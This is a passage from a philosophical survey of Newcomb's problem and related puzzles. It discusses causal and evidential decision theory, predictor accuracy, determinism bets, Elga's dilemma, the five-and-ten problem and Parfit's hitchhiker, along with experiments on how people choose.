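Neal concludes that CDT recommends taking one box if the predictor simulates the chooser and both boxes if it bases its prediction on groups. He admits that the simulation may seem to violate the conditions of the problem. The conclusion also depends on functionalism, and someone who is sure that a simulation would feel nothing can be sure that she isn't one. But the argument shows that two predictors can be equally accurate and still call for different choices under CDT. If Anna could be the simulation, her choice might affect the prediction, which it can't do if the predictor has only studied her character.

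### Nearly perfect and perfect predictors

Improving a predictor's accuracy from 99% to 100% raises the expected value of one-boxing by $10,000, the same amount as improving it from 60% to 61%. Neither EDT nor CDT treats the step to 100% as special. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think the predictor's infallibility matters, and that people who think so are under a well-known kind of cognitive illusion.

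People understandably think it matters whether the predictor is perfect. With a perfect predictor, nobody leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing. If the predictor is wrong about one two-boxer in ten million, that player leaves with $1,001,000, so the outcome two-boxers have in mind does happen to somebody.

However, "infallible" in that paper means certain to be correct in fact, which isn't the same as being correct whatever the player does. Suppose Ben writes down "heads", a friend tosses a coin, and a witness you trust completely tells you that Ben was right. You are certain that his guess was correct, but he would have been wrong if the coin had landed tails. Similarly, you can be certain that a forecast is correct without knowing whether it would have been different if the player had chosen differently.

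CDT's advice depends on whether choosing differently would change what is in the box. If it would, CDT can recommend one-boxing even when the link between the choice and the contents is unreliable. If it wouldn't, CDT recommends taking both boxes even when the forecast is certain to be right. A forecast that the choice influences therefore differs in kind from one that merely matches it, and improving a predictor's accuracy from 99.99% to 100% doesn't turn the second kind into the first.

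Very high accuracy does matter in practice. Neal notes that a player who hears that the predictor is right 90% of the time may suspect that she is one of the other 10%. She would find it harder to believe she is an exception if the predictor were wrong about only one person in ten thousand. Neal also doubts that a player could ever be absolutely certain that the predictor was perfect.

### Attempts to dissolve the problem

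Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, claim that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant and that the stipulation of perfect prediction is "a red herring". (Benford worked with Newcomb, who told him that he would take one box, since "why fight a God-like being?") They think the two sides are playing different games. Let *y* be the choice and *g* the forecast. The probability of any combination of the two can be written in two ways:

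P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*)

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*)

A player they call Fearful uses the first line. She assumes that the predictor sets P(*g* | *y*), its accuracy, and that she sets P(*y*), so she takes one box. Realist uses the second line. He assumes that the predictor sets P(*g*) and that he sets P(*y* | *g*). He makes P(*y* | *g*) the same for both forecasts because his choice does not depend on the forecast, and he takes both boxes.

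Wolpert and Benford prove that these assumptions conflict. Let α be the accuracy and *z* the probability of one-boxing, and suppose the player might make either choice. The odds that she takes one box are α*z* to (1 − α)(1 − *z*) if the forecast was one box, and (1 − α)*z* to α(1 − *z*) if the forecast was both boxes. If her choice is independent of the forecast, as Realist assumes, these odds must be equal. That requires α² = (1 − α)², so α must be one half. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which game the player is in, and that once the game is specified, there is only one right answer.

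The proof is correct, but two-boxers don't have to make Realist's assumption. Neal replies that a forecast can be statistically related to a choice without causally depending on it, and that treating the two as independent removes the predictor's skill, which defines the problem.

Accuracy also matters more than Wolpert and Benford suggest. The conflict they prove disappears when the predictor does no better than chance, and EDT's advice changes at an accuracy of 0.5005. They see it as a merit that their analysis stays the same if the predictor makes its "prediction" after watching the player choose. But then her choice would determine what went into the box, and even causal decision theorists would take one box. Because their analysis treats both cases alike, it leaves out what evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about.

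Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, makes everything depend on whether the player thinks the predictor has really finished. Let *m* be the probability she gives to its being able to observe her choice and then change what is in the opaque box. If the predictor does get this second move, it puts the million in for a one-boxer and takes it out for a two-boxer. Whatever is in the box at first, one-boxing is better by

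1,000,000 × *m* − 1,000 dollars.

A player who cares only about expected money should therefore take one box if *m* is at least 0.001. In Weber's model, a predictor that knows her belief can work out what she will do, so it always fills the box correctly the first time and never needs its second move. Even if it knew nothing about individual players, and their beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it could predict one-boxing for all of them and be right 99.9% of the time.

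For players who care about risk, Weber finds two thresholds for *m*, depending on whether the box starts out empty or full. For example, a cautious player might value money by its square root. If the box starts empty, she should take one box only if *m* is at least about 3.2%, because $1,000 means a lot to someone who would otherwise leave with nothing. If it starts full, about 0.05% is enough, because another $1,000 matters very little to someone who already has a million.

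Weber's calculation is sound, but it doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor can't change the contents after making its forecast. In that case *m* is zero, and his model recommends taking both boxes. A causal decision theorist can accept what he says about higher values of *m*, because the choice could then affect the money. His result is still useful for interpreting what people do, since someone with even a slight suspicion of cheating has a good causal reason to take one box.

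Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argues that Newcomb's problem has no right choice because it is a pseudo-problem. He compares it to the Liar paradox, "This sentence is false." Suppose a player decides to do the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, and the predictor forecasts whatever she will choose. She has then decided to do the opposite of whatever she chooses, which is impossible. Slezak thinks the player is playing a game against herself, which the predictor disguises. Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, also call the problem ill-formed, but because they think its set-up generates an endless regress.

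Slezak's contradiction arises only if the player is trying to prove the predictor wrong. Anna wants money, and she can take both boxes while fully expecting the predictor to have foreseen it. "I will take both boxes" doesn't refer to the forecast, so it doesn't refer to itself. His objection fits the version with transparent boxes better. Neal mentions a player in that version who takes both boxes if she sees the million and only one if she doesn't, so no forecast about her can be correct.

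Slezak also thinks that the predictor's powers are inherently occult and that looking for a causal explanation of them is a mistake. But the predictor he describes is right only 95% of the time, and Neal's scheme shows how a predictor could do better than chance by ordinary means. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about a book on EDT, the problem doesn't even require a suitable predictor, as long as the player believes that her choice has been predicted.

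Slezak proposes a laboratory version. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, and a computer could use this signal to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between forecast and choice. The player needs time to think after the predictor has finished, because anything she thinks before then could influence the forecast.

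### What people do

In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem at the end of a session of other games. They told the participants that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their final choice. The first box held 20 points, and the second held either 250 points or nothing. According to the instructions, 92% of earlier participants who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. On these figures, participants could expect 230 points if they took only the second box and 62.5 if they took both. Of the 40 participants, 65% took only the second box.

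In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky connect this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. Many people competed when they knew what the other player had done, whether that was competing or cooperating, but cooperated when they didn't know. Shafir and Tversky think that people facing uncertainty often fail to consider what they would do in each possible case. A one-boxer who considered each case might notice that she would want the extra points whether the other box was full or empty.

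Neal doubts that these participants faced a genuine Newcomb problem. The program didn't exist, only about a dollar was at stake, and the session covered several dozen questions in about 40 minutes, so people probably thought little about this question. Shafir and Tversky did find afterwards that a simple rule based on the participants' earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

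Larger experiments with real money have since tested whether people one-box when they know nothing about the predictor's record. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants one box with $1 and another with $3 or nothing. They told some participants, falsely, that an AI system had predicted their choice, and told others that a random device had determined what was in the second box. In the second study, some participants also exchanged messages with an AI system or watched a random draw before choosing.

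| Share taking one box | Random device | AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First study (200 people) | 26% | 41% |
| Second study, no interaction | 15.3% | 45% |
| Second study, with interaction | 15.3% | 42% |

The participants who one-boxed against a random device gave up a dollar for nothing, so some one-boxing probably comes from confusion or carelessness. But the AI label clearly made one-boxing more common. Naito and Shirado interpret this increase as a shift from causal to evidential reasoning.

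Their figures don't fit that interpretation very well. With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT favours one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above two thirds. Participants in the second study who heard about an AI prediction put its accuracy at about 62% on average. At that level, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so EDT also recommends taking both. Some participants may have trusted the AI much more than average, but one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates.

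In another study, participants played five rounds and learned the prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted two-boxing, so the second box was always empty. One-boxing became less common in this group, but 30.6% still took one box in the last round, after seeing that the second box had been empty in all four earlier rounds.

Some one-boxers may believe that their choice affects the money. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online experiments about an imaginary game show. A player could take or refuse $1,000, and a machine had already paid $1 million into her bank account if it had predicted that she would refuse. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, which is equivalent to one-boxing. In the second, only 31 of 92 did.

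The second version explained that the machine had collected its information before the show. It also tested whether participants understood what they would get if the machine was wrong, whereas the first asked only about correct predictions. The researchers think these questions made the bigger difference, because Shafir and Tversky had also described an ordinary source for the prediction and still found mostly one-boxers. But the two experiments recruited people from different websites, and each excluded about 71% of its participants, many presumably for failing the comprehension questions. The contrast shows that people's answers depend heavily on how the problem is presented, but it doesn't show exactly which change mattered.

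The researchers also asked participants to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen. Of the 61 people in the second experiment who took the $1,000, 56 said they would prefer to learn that they had taken it. A causal decision theorist should hope to learn that she had refused it, because she would then almost certainly be a millionaire. Perhaps the 56 thought they were being asked whether they stood by their choice.

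## Betting on a choice the past has settled: can a determined agent deliberate?

A person can win or lose money on what she was always going to do even if nobody predicts it. In Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy has a slip of paper with a proposition, P, written on it, and Suzie must take one of two bets that P is true. Bet 1 wins her $10 if P is true and loses her $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins her $1 if P is true and loses her $10 if it is false. Before she chooses, Billy tells her that P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

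| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie believes Billy and accepts soft determinism, the view that determinism is true and people still act freely. If she takes Bet 2, the past determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. She is betting on whether she was pre-committed, in Leong's wide sense, to Bet 2, and her choice will reveal the answer with certainty.

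Causal decision theory nevertheless seems to recommend Bet 1. Let *q* be Suzie's credence in P. Nothing she does now can affect the distant past, so the theory uses the same *q* for both bets:

Bet 1: 10*q* − (1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 1 dollars

Bet 2: *q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 10 dollars

Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 whatever *q* is. But evidential decision theory recommends Bet 2. P is certainly false if the agent takes Bet 1 and certainly true if the agent takes Bet 2, so the theory values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1.

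A bet on a proposition that mentions the bet may look like a trick, so Ahmed has Suzie raise her hand to take Bet 1 and lower it to take Bet 2. P is then only the claim that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand.

### Betting against the laws of nature

Suppose P is true, so Suzie is going to lower her hand. On Lewis's account, we work out what would happen if she raised it by imagining the same past with a tiny miracle just before the choice. P would still be true, because it is about the past, so she would win $10. But she can win it only if the laws of nature fail. Ahmed concludes that Bet 1 amounts to staking $1, at 10 to 1, on the laws failing within the next few minutes, and Suzie is certain that they won't.

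Two-boxers already accept that their theory tends to leave them poorer, so they might accept the same result here. Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the case on, in philosophy seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2, and that the causal decision theorists among them denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. This evidence is informal, but it suggests the case troubles people who are comfortable taking both boxes. The case is also harder to dismiss as science fiction than Newcomb's problem, because many sensible people believe in soft determinism.

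One could object that two of the four outcomes in the table can't happen. Without them, Bet 1 loses $1, Bet 2 wins $1, and any theory recommends Bet 2. Ahmed replies that followers of CDT aren't entitled to leave those outcomes out, because CDT weights the impossible $10 by Suzie's credence in P. Leaving out impossible outcomes would also undermine the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where two of the four outcomes never happen either.

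### Elga's dilemma

Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* explains why determinism is a problem for CDT. Under CDT, an agent should hold fixed whatever she can't causally influence, including the past and the laws. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together entail what she will do, so we can't hold both fixed and vary her choice.

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) turns this into a dilemma with two cases. In both, a person can raise her hand or keep it down, and she thinks a deterministic theory, D, is more likely true than false.

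In the first case, raising her hand affirms D and keeping it down denies D. She cares only about affirming truths and denying falsehoods, so it seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

In the second case, let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a large prize, *M*, if H is true and a small bonus, *T*, if she keeps her hand down. H being true corresponds to the million being in the opaque box, and the bonus to the visible $1,000. She can't influence H, so by dominance reasoning she should keep her hand down.

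Elga proves that no theory can give both verdicts if it values an act by supposing that the agent performs it and averaging over what might then be the case. EDT and the standard versions of CDT work this way. The letters below stand for the probabilities on each supposition. Two entries are zero because D and H together guarantee that she raises her hand, and D without H guarantees that she keeps it down.

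| Supposing that she | D and H | H only | D only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises her hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Keeps it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

1. In the first case, affirming D is right with probability *a*, and denying it is right with probability *d* + *f*. If she should affirm it, *a* is greater than *d* + *f*, and so greater than *d*.
2. In the second case, raising her hand is worth *M*(*a* + *b*), and keeping it down is worth *Md* + *T*. If she should keep it down however small the bonus is, *a* + *b* can't be greater than *d*, so *a* can't be either.
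3. These two results contradict each other.

Followers of EDT avoid the conflict by rejecting the second verdict, which they never wanted. Elga, who accepts CDT, thinks there are viable ways to reject either verdict or the shared method of valuing acts, but he finds all three so appealing that he wishes he didn't have to give one up.

A causal decision theorist might say that if Suzie had acted differently, the distant past would have been slightly different too. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* credits Cian Dorr with a strong case for this view. A version of CDT built on it recommends Bet 2, but that version also gives up dominance reasoning in Elga's second case. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* shows that Billy could also adapt his bet so that P specifies yesterday's actual state of the universe and leaves only the laws open. A theory that holds the laws fixed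 will then recommend the losing bet again.

### Two replies to the dilemma

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) objects that Elga's proof uses the same credences for both cases. A person's credence about what she will do can change while she deliberates, as in Skyrms's model, and different prizes can shift it in different directions.

In Fusco's example, a woman in Hoboken is 75% confident that she will stay there tonight rather than take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left money where it expects her to be, either $10 in Hoboken or $15 in Secaucus. Under CDT, staying is worth 0.75 × 10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × 15 = $3.75. She leans towards staying, becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and stays.

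Suppose a different predictor has paid her $20 if it predicted she would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever it predicted. Going is worth $5 more whatever her credence about the prediction, so she takes the bus. She starts with the same credences in both cases, but they differ by the time she acts.

The example is consistent, but it isn't much like Elga's cases. In New Jersey, both verdicts already follow from the woman's starting credences. Elga's inequalities conflict for any one set of credences, including those a person has at the end of deliberation. Fusco says that in the second case keeping the hand down is always better, whatever the person believes about her own act and however large the prizes are. If so, *a* is never greater than *d*, and affirming D in the first case is never better than denying it, however her credences change. A change in credences wouldn't help Suzie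 either, since Bet 1 is $9 better whatever her credences are.

Kment changes the theory instead. He has an agent ask how good each act would be given the facts that her decision doesn't affect, assuming that the act is compatible with those facts. This amounts to following EDT if she supposes that the facts determine her act, and CDT if she supposes that they don't. The act's overall value is an average of its EDT and CDT values, weighted according to how confident she is that her act is determined. Suzie is certain that hers is, so she follows EDT and wins her dollar.

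This works for Suzie, but it could change a great deal in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100 whichever choice Anna makes, and the weight on EDT is simply her credence *k* that unaffected facts determine her act. One-boxing is then better by

979,000 × *k* − 1,000 × (1 − *k*) dollars,

which is positive once *k* is above about 0.1%. Anna would have to be almost sure that her choice isn't determined before she took both boxes. Kment accepts that his view disagrees with ordinary CDT about some Newcomb cases and that he must restrict the dominance principle, but many two-boxers would find this too much to give up.

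Others have tried to repair CDT while keeping two-boxing. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, argue that rational agents face choices even when they take determinism seriously. Elga describes their theory as leaving out combinations of acts and circumstances that conflict with the laws of nature. A reply, *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2022), grants that their theory may deal with Ahmed's cases but doubts that it still recommends taking both boxes in every Newcomb problem. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* offers two other repairs, one of which adds impossible worlds to the usual account of what would have happened.

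### Is Suzie making a choice?

Perhaps Suzie has no decision to make, in which case CDT doesn't give her bad advice. Fusco attributes this defense of CDT to James Joyce. If the deterministic theory is true, one of Suzie's two options is impossible, though she doesn't know which. Joyce concludes that decision theorists can ignore the possibility that the theory is true and consider only what she should do if it is false.

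Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, argues more generally that someone who is sure of determinism can't consistently deliberate. On his account of CDT, an agent tries to estimate how good each option would be given everything causally upstream of her choice. If determinism is true, those facts rule out one of her two options, so one of the values she is trying to estimate doesn't exist. Solomon, in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, finds a similar tension in the reasoning that supports two-boxing, which gives some weight to impossible combinations of act and circumstance even though we can't say how good those combinations would be.

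Ahmed replies that a theory of decision should apply to the decisions people actually face, whether or not the past determines them. If we found evidence for determinism, we would still want advice about which bet to take.

He also gives a version of the bet without determinism. Let Q be a proposition about the distant past, and suppose the laws make Q 80% likely to be true if Suzie takes the second bet and 20% likely if she takes the first. The first bet wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. The first is $2 better either way, so CDT recommends it, even though Suzie should expect to lose 20 cents on it and win 20 cents on the second. Both options are possible here, so we can't explain the problem by denying that she has a choice.

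Pruss's argument is strongest against a person who tries to compare her options given a complete description of the past, which nobody has. Suzie can see that anyone who takes Bet 2 wins and anyone who takes Bet 1 loses, and she can compare those results without knowing which bet the past has ruled out.

### Incompatible idealizations and the word "could"

Leong's idea of effective pre-commitment drew a related objection from a commenter on his 2018 argument. The commenter pointed out that decision theorists idealize people as agents, who make free choices at the branching points of a tree. Calling someone effectively pre-committed treats her as a physical system whose next step is already fixed. The commenter argued that we can use either picture, but that using both for the same choice risks contradiction. He concluded that there is no fact about what a rational agent should do in Newcomb's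 problem until we specify which idealization "rational agent" refers to.

Leong replied that deciding doesn't require that one could have done several things, in the sense meant by believers in undetermined free will. It requires only the ability to construct counterfactuals, which describe what would happen if one did various things. He uses the example of a student with an exam. Even if the past fixes whether she will study, she can imagine studying and passing, imagine not studying and failing, and study because she prefers the first. This comparison is part of how the past causes her to study.

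Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a similar account of "could" in 2008. On his view, a person planning her actions labels an outcome as reachable if it would happen if she decided on it. In this sense, she could take both boxes even if she is certain to take one, because only her own decision prevents it. She couldn't jump over the moon, whatever she decided. In 2009, Anna Salamon described agents that list the things they "could" do, work out what "would" happen after each, and then do the one they "should". The list is part of how such an agent works, so a deterministic machine can have one.

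These accounts answer the charge that calling a determined act a choice is contradictory. The two pictures describe the same event, and the tree of options is part of the agent's reasoning. But the accounts don't tell us how to work out what would happen under each option. Suzie can label both bets as reachable and still not know whether to imagine a different past or a broken law of nature when she considers the bet she won't take. So the commenter is right that the idealization needs to be specified further, and people who disagree about Newcomb's problem will specify it differently.

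### Predicting one's own choice

Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so a person deciding between options can't assign probabilities to them. Wolfgang Spohn had defended a similar thesis in the 1970s. If they were right, the models of Skyrms and Fusco would be impossible, since both follow an agent's changing credence about what she will do.

One of Levi and Spohn's arguments is about betting. Suppose we measure how likely a person thinks something is by the odds she would accept on it. Anna is choosing between soup and salad and slightly prefers the salad. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she has the soup. She might pay $9 for it, order the soup and come out a dollar ahead. This would show that she cares more about a dollar than about having salad instead of soup, not that she thought she was 90% likely to have soup. Levi and Spohn also thought that probabilities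 for one's own choices would be useless, because to choose well Anna needs to know how good each lunch would be, not how likely she is to order it.

Joyce replied in 2002 that the betting argument relies on a poor way of measuring belief. He also thought that people need beliefs about their own decisions to decide. When Anna makes up her mind to have soup, she comes to believe that she will, and the belief helps make itself true. In the same year, Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments and suggested that people can deliberate about a choice while also predicting it.

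The replies seem right about ordinary uncertainty. Anna can tell a friend that she will probably have the soup while she is still reading the menu, and her estimate may be well founded even if it plays no part in her choice. But Levi pointed out that if she is already certain she won't have the salad, she can't treat it as something she might choose.

This limits what Anna can discover about her own commitment before she chooses on Friday. She can remember how she behaved in similar games, ask people who know her, and conclude that she probably has a one-boxing disposition. She can still deliberate after that, because evidence of a disposition doesn't make her certain of what she will do. If she became certain, she would have nothing left to decide.

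Asking someone who knows the answer might not help either. If Anna does the opposite of any forecast she hears, like Slezak's player, nobody can tell her correctly what she will choose, though a predictor that kept its forecast from her could still be right. If she doesn't react this way, she might hear that she will take one box and then take it. But hearing the forecast may have helped cause her choice, in which case she has learned less about her earlier commitment than it seems.

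*Decisions are not about changing the world*, a forum post, treats deciding as a kind of discovery, in which an agent learns which possible world she lives in. This fits Suzie quite well, since she learns from taking Bet 2 that she lives in a world where the past led her to take it. But she can't learn this by waiting. She has to compare the bets first, and what she learns depends on the result.

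### The five-and-ten problem

A computer program that reasons about its own choice can go wrong in a way that shows why the "would" matters. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discussed a version of this "five-and-ten problem" in 2018. A deterministic program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it keeps the bill it takes. It has access to the rules and its own code. It searches at length for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*." If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

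This looks like a safe way to get $10. But let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of S that the program can find in the time it has.
2. The program then takes the 5, because S gives a higher payoff for the 5 than for the 10.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the 10. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
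5. So if S is provable, it is true. The program knows its own code, so it can prove this too.
6. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
7. If the time limit is long enough, the program finds a proof of S and takes the 5.

The program has proved "If I take the 10, I get 0," which is true in the logician's sense because the program doesn't take the 10. But the program uses the statement to predict what would happen if it did take the 10, and that prediction is wrong.

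One proposed repair is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before it compares payoffs, the program looks for a proof that it won't take a particular bill. If it finds one, it immediately takes that bill. Suppose it could prove S. Taking the 10 pays 10, not 0, so S and the rules together imply that the program won't take the 10. If its first search runs somewhat longer than the second, the program would find this proof and take the 10, which would make the proof's conclusion false. So if the program's logic proves only truths, it can't prove S within the limit, and it takes the 10.

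The drawback is that the program can't prove in advance what it will do. If it proved that it would take the 10, it would also have proved that it wouldn't take the 5, and that would make it take the 5. Someone who trusts the program's logic can work out from the code that it takes the 10, but the program can't prove this within its own search. By design, the repair leaves the program with something like the ignorance that Levi and Spohn thought every deliberating agent must have. If the program's logic were flawed, the repair might also make it take the 5 because it had proved that it wouldn't.

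### Moving the decision to an earlier time

Since 2025, contributors to Leong's forum have suggested that Newcomb's problem seems hard because we are wrong about when the decision is made. In one version, a person stops being an agent once an unbreakable commitment or the laws of physics have fixed all her later acts. From then on she only carries out what she has already decided, much as Schwarz said of a bound agent. On this view, if the predictor is perfect, Anna has nothing to decide when she reaches the boxes, because she decided the last time she thought about this kind of problem before the predictor scanned her brain.

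The proposal relies on a comparison with a programmer who submits code to play for her. An expert reads the code and fills the boxes accordingly. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that she should submit code that takes one box, but only because she writes the code before anyone reads it, as Burgess would point out. The example doesn't show that someone who first hears of the game after the scan has already made the same decision.

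Determinism causes a further problem. A scan finds out what Anna is like without making her like that, so it doesn't fix her later acts. If the laws of physics fix them, they also fixed what she thought before the scan, and by the same rule she wasn't deciding then either. We would have to move the decision back to before she was born, and in Suzie's case to before Christmas Day, 10 million BC.

A better test is to ask what the person could control at the earlier time. Schwarz applies it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* to Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if an excellent predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before looking inside, the player must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

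| Choice, then bet | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the player could settle both steps at once, CDT would advise against any plan that bets on "right". The first row is $50 worse than the fourth whatever the forecast was, and the third is $50 worse than the second. But if she has firmly chosen one box and only the bet remains, she is almost certain that the predictor foresaw her choice, so she should bet on "right". Schwarz accepts this mismatch because the player controls only the choice in front of her, and a table of complete plans misrepresents her situation unless she can settle both steps at once.

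Anna's deposit passes this test because leaving it on Monday gives her a strong reason to take one box on Friday. Thinking about decision theory years earlier usually doesn't pass, because she can form an opinion about a puzzle without gaining any control over what she will do when she faces it. One defender of the proposal says anyone who decided that rationality means winning has thereby decided to take one box, even if she has never heard of the game. This is close to Spohn's claim that a player is committed simply by being rational, and it has the same weakness, since two-boxers can value winning too.

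Another contributor argues that an act isn't free if someone can predict it better than chance, however hard the person tries to be unpredictable. For example, someone might lose a $100,000 bet that nobody could predict, on more than three quarters of the days in a month, which side of the bed she would get out of. On this view, a free player should take both boxes, while a player who isn't free has no decision to make and can only hope that she will take only one.

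But someone who struggles to be unpredictable can still do what she thinks best. Nozick's predictor also leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random, so it doesn't need to know how a coin will land. Anna could therefore pass this test of freedom because she could have tossed a coin, and still be easy to predict because she didn't.

One reader answered that a calculator still has to do the sum 71 + 12, even though anyone who can add knows it will show 83. Similarly, if Suzie lowers her hand because she has seen that Bet 2 wins, her reasoning is one of the steps by which the state of the world in 10 million BC led her to lower it.

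## The hitchhiker and the lost coin toss: keeping commitments never made

Anna doesn't know what is in the opaque box when she chooses on Friday. In other cases, the agent already knows the outcome, and keeping a commitment seems only to cost her money.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in the desert and the only other driver around is a stranger. Parfit can't pay him now, but offers him a large reward once they reach Parfit's home. Parfit is "transparent", so a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. If he always does what is best for him at the time, he won't pay once he is home, because he will already have had his lift. So he can't honestly promise to pay, and the stranger leaves him in the desert.

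*Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) spells out the assumptions the story depends on. Parfit wants only to get home and keep his money, so he doesn't care about promises. He can't bind himself to pay, and the stranger can't make him. If he would feel worse about cheating the stranger than about losing the money, he would pay, and the stranger could safely give him a lift.

### What the driver needs to know

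Gauthier's farmer, who couldn't sincerely promise to return his neighbour's help with the harvest, has the same problem. In a story by John Broome, a shepherd with this problem meets a wolf in a narrow pass. If the wolf attacks, it will probably catch only a scrawny sheep, but half the flock will die of fright or fall over a cliff. Both would do better if the wolf let the flock through and the shepherd then handed over his juiciest lamb. But once the flock is safe, the shepherd has no reason to hand over the lamb, and the wolf knows this.

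Parfit, Gauthier and Broome use the word "transparent" differently. Parfit's stranger can detect Parfit's beliefs, Gauthier's neighbour can detect his dispositions, and Broome's wolf can detect the shepherd's intentions. Greene argues that each case depends on whether the other party can reliably predict what the agent will do. If the stranger sees that Parfit sincerely believes he will pay, but expects him to change his mind on his doorstep, the stranger will drive on. He will stop for a Parfit who believes he won't pay if he expects him to change his mind and pay after all.

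Greene seems right, though his point matters less for Gauthier than for Parfit or Broome. A stranger who knew that Parfit had a settled disposition to pay his debts would know most of what he needed to. But the stranger wouldn't need to know this if, for example, he had noticed that nearly everyone from Parfit's town pays.

Greene sets the reward at $1,000 and the value of the rescue at $1,000,000. He suggests a 90% chance of rescue for a traveller who would pay and a 10% chance for one who wouldn't. Since the traveller pays only if the stranger rescues him, the two kinds of traveller can expect the following at the outset:

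| | Chance of rescue | Value if rescued | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 90% | $999,000 | $899,100 |
| Would not pay | 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

Being someone who would pay is worth $799,100 more than being someone who would not. If the driver is equally accurate about both kinds of traveller, the payer does better on average as long as that accuracy is above about 0.50025.

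### Newcomb's problem with the box open

These are the odds and prizes of Newcomb's problem, and Greene thinks the hitchhiker's problem is the same one with the box open. He uses James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, in which a psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill on your way to the bank. Last Friday, the psychologist paid a million dollars into your account if he predicted you would refuse the bill. If you check your balance on your phone before you answer, you are in the position of the rescued hitchhiker. Under both CDT and EDT, you should then take the thousand as well, as with transparent boxes.

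The hitchhiker's case differs from the one with transparent boxes in that a traveller left in the desert never has to decide whether to pay, while someone who sees an empty box still has a choice to make. A rescued traveller can therefore learn something about himself before he decides whether to pay. If half of all stranded travellers would pay, then out of every 100 the driver rescues 45 who would pay and 5 who wouldn't. A traveller who has no idea what he will do can infer from being in the car that he will probably pay, though he may be one of the 5 who won't.

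Greene thinks that such cases are common. People decide whether to marry someone, grant him parole or give him a security clearance partly by predicting what he will do afterwards, and their predictions need only be slightly better than chance. People also predict their own choices. Suppose a runner who can't face her usual four laps of the park promises herself that she can stop after three. The promise gets her out of the door only if she believes it. If she expects to decide after the third lap that she might as well run the fourth, she stays at home.

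The same problem can arise for people who aren't selfish. A psychologist might give a good charity $1 million if he predicts that you will decline his next offer, and then offer to give the charity $1,000. Someone who wants only to do the most good would accept, and the charity would usually get just the $1,000.

Schwarz, replying to a reader of his blog, doubts that everyday life has so many of these problems. They would be common if people cared only about money or pleasure, but real people also care about their integrity, their reputation and doing the right thing. A hitchhiker who cares enough about such things pays because he prefers to, and standard decision theory also recommends paying. Ben might get his lift because anyone who talks to him for five minutes can tell that he pays his debts. That would be an implicit pre-commitment that poses no problem for any theory.

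### Commitments made and commitments imagined

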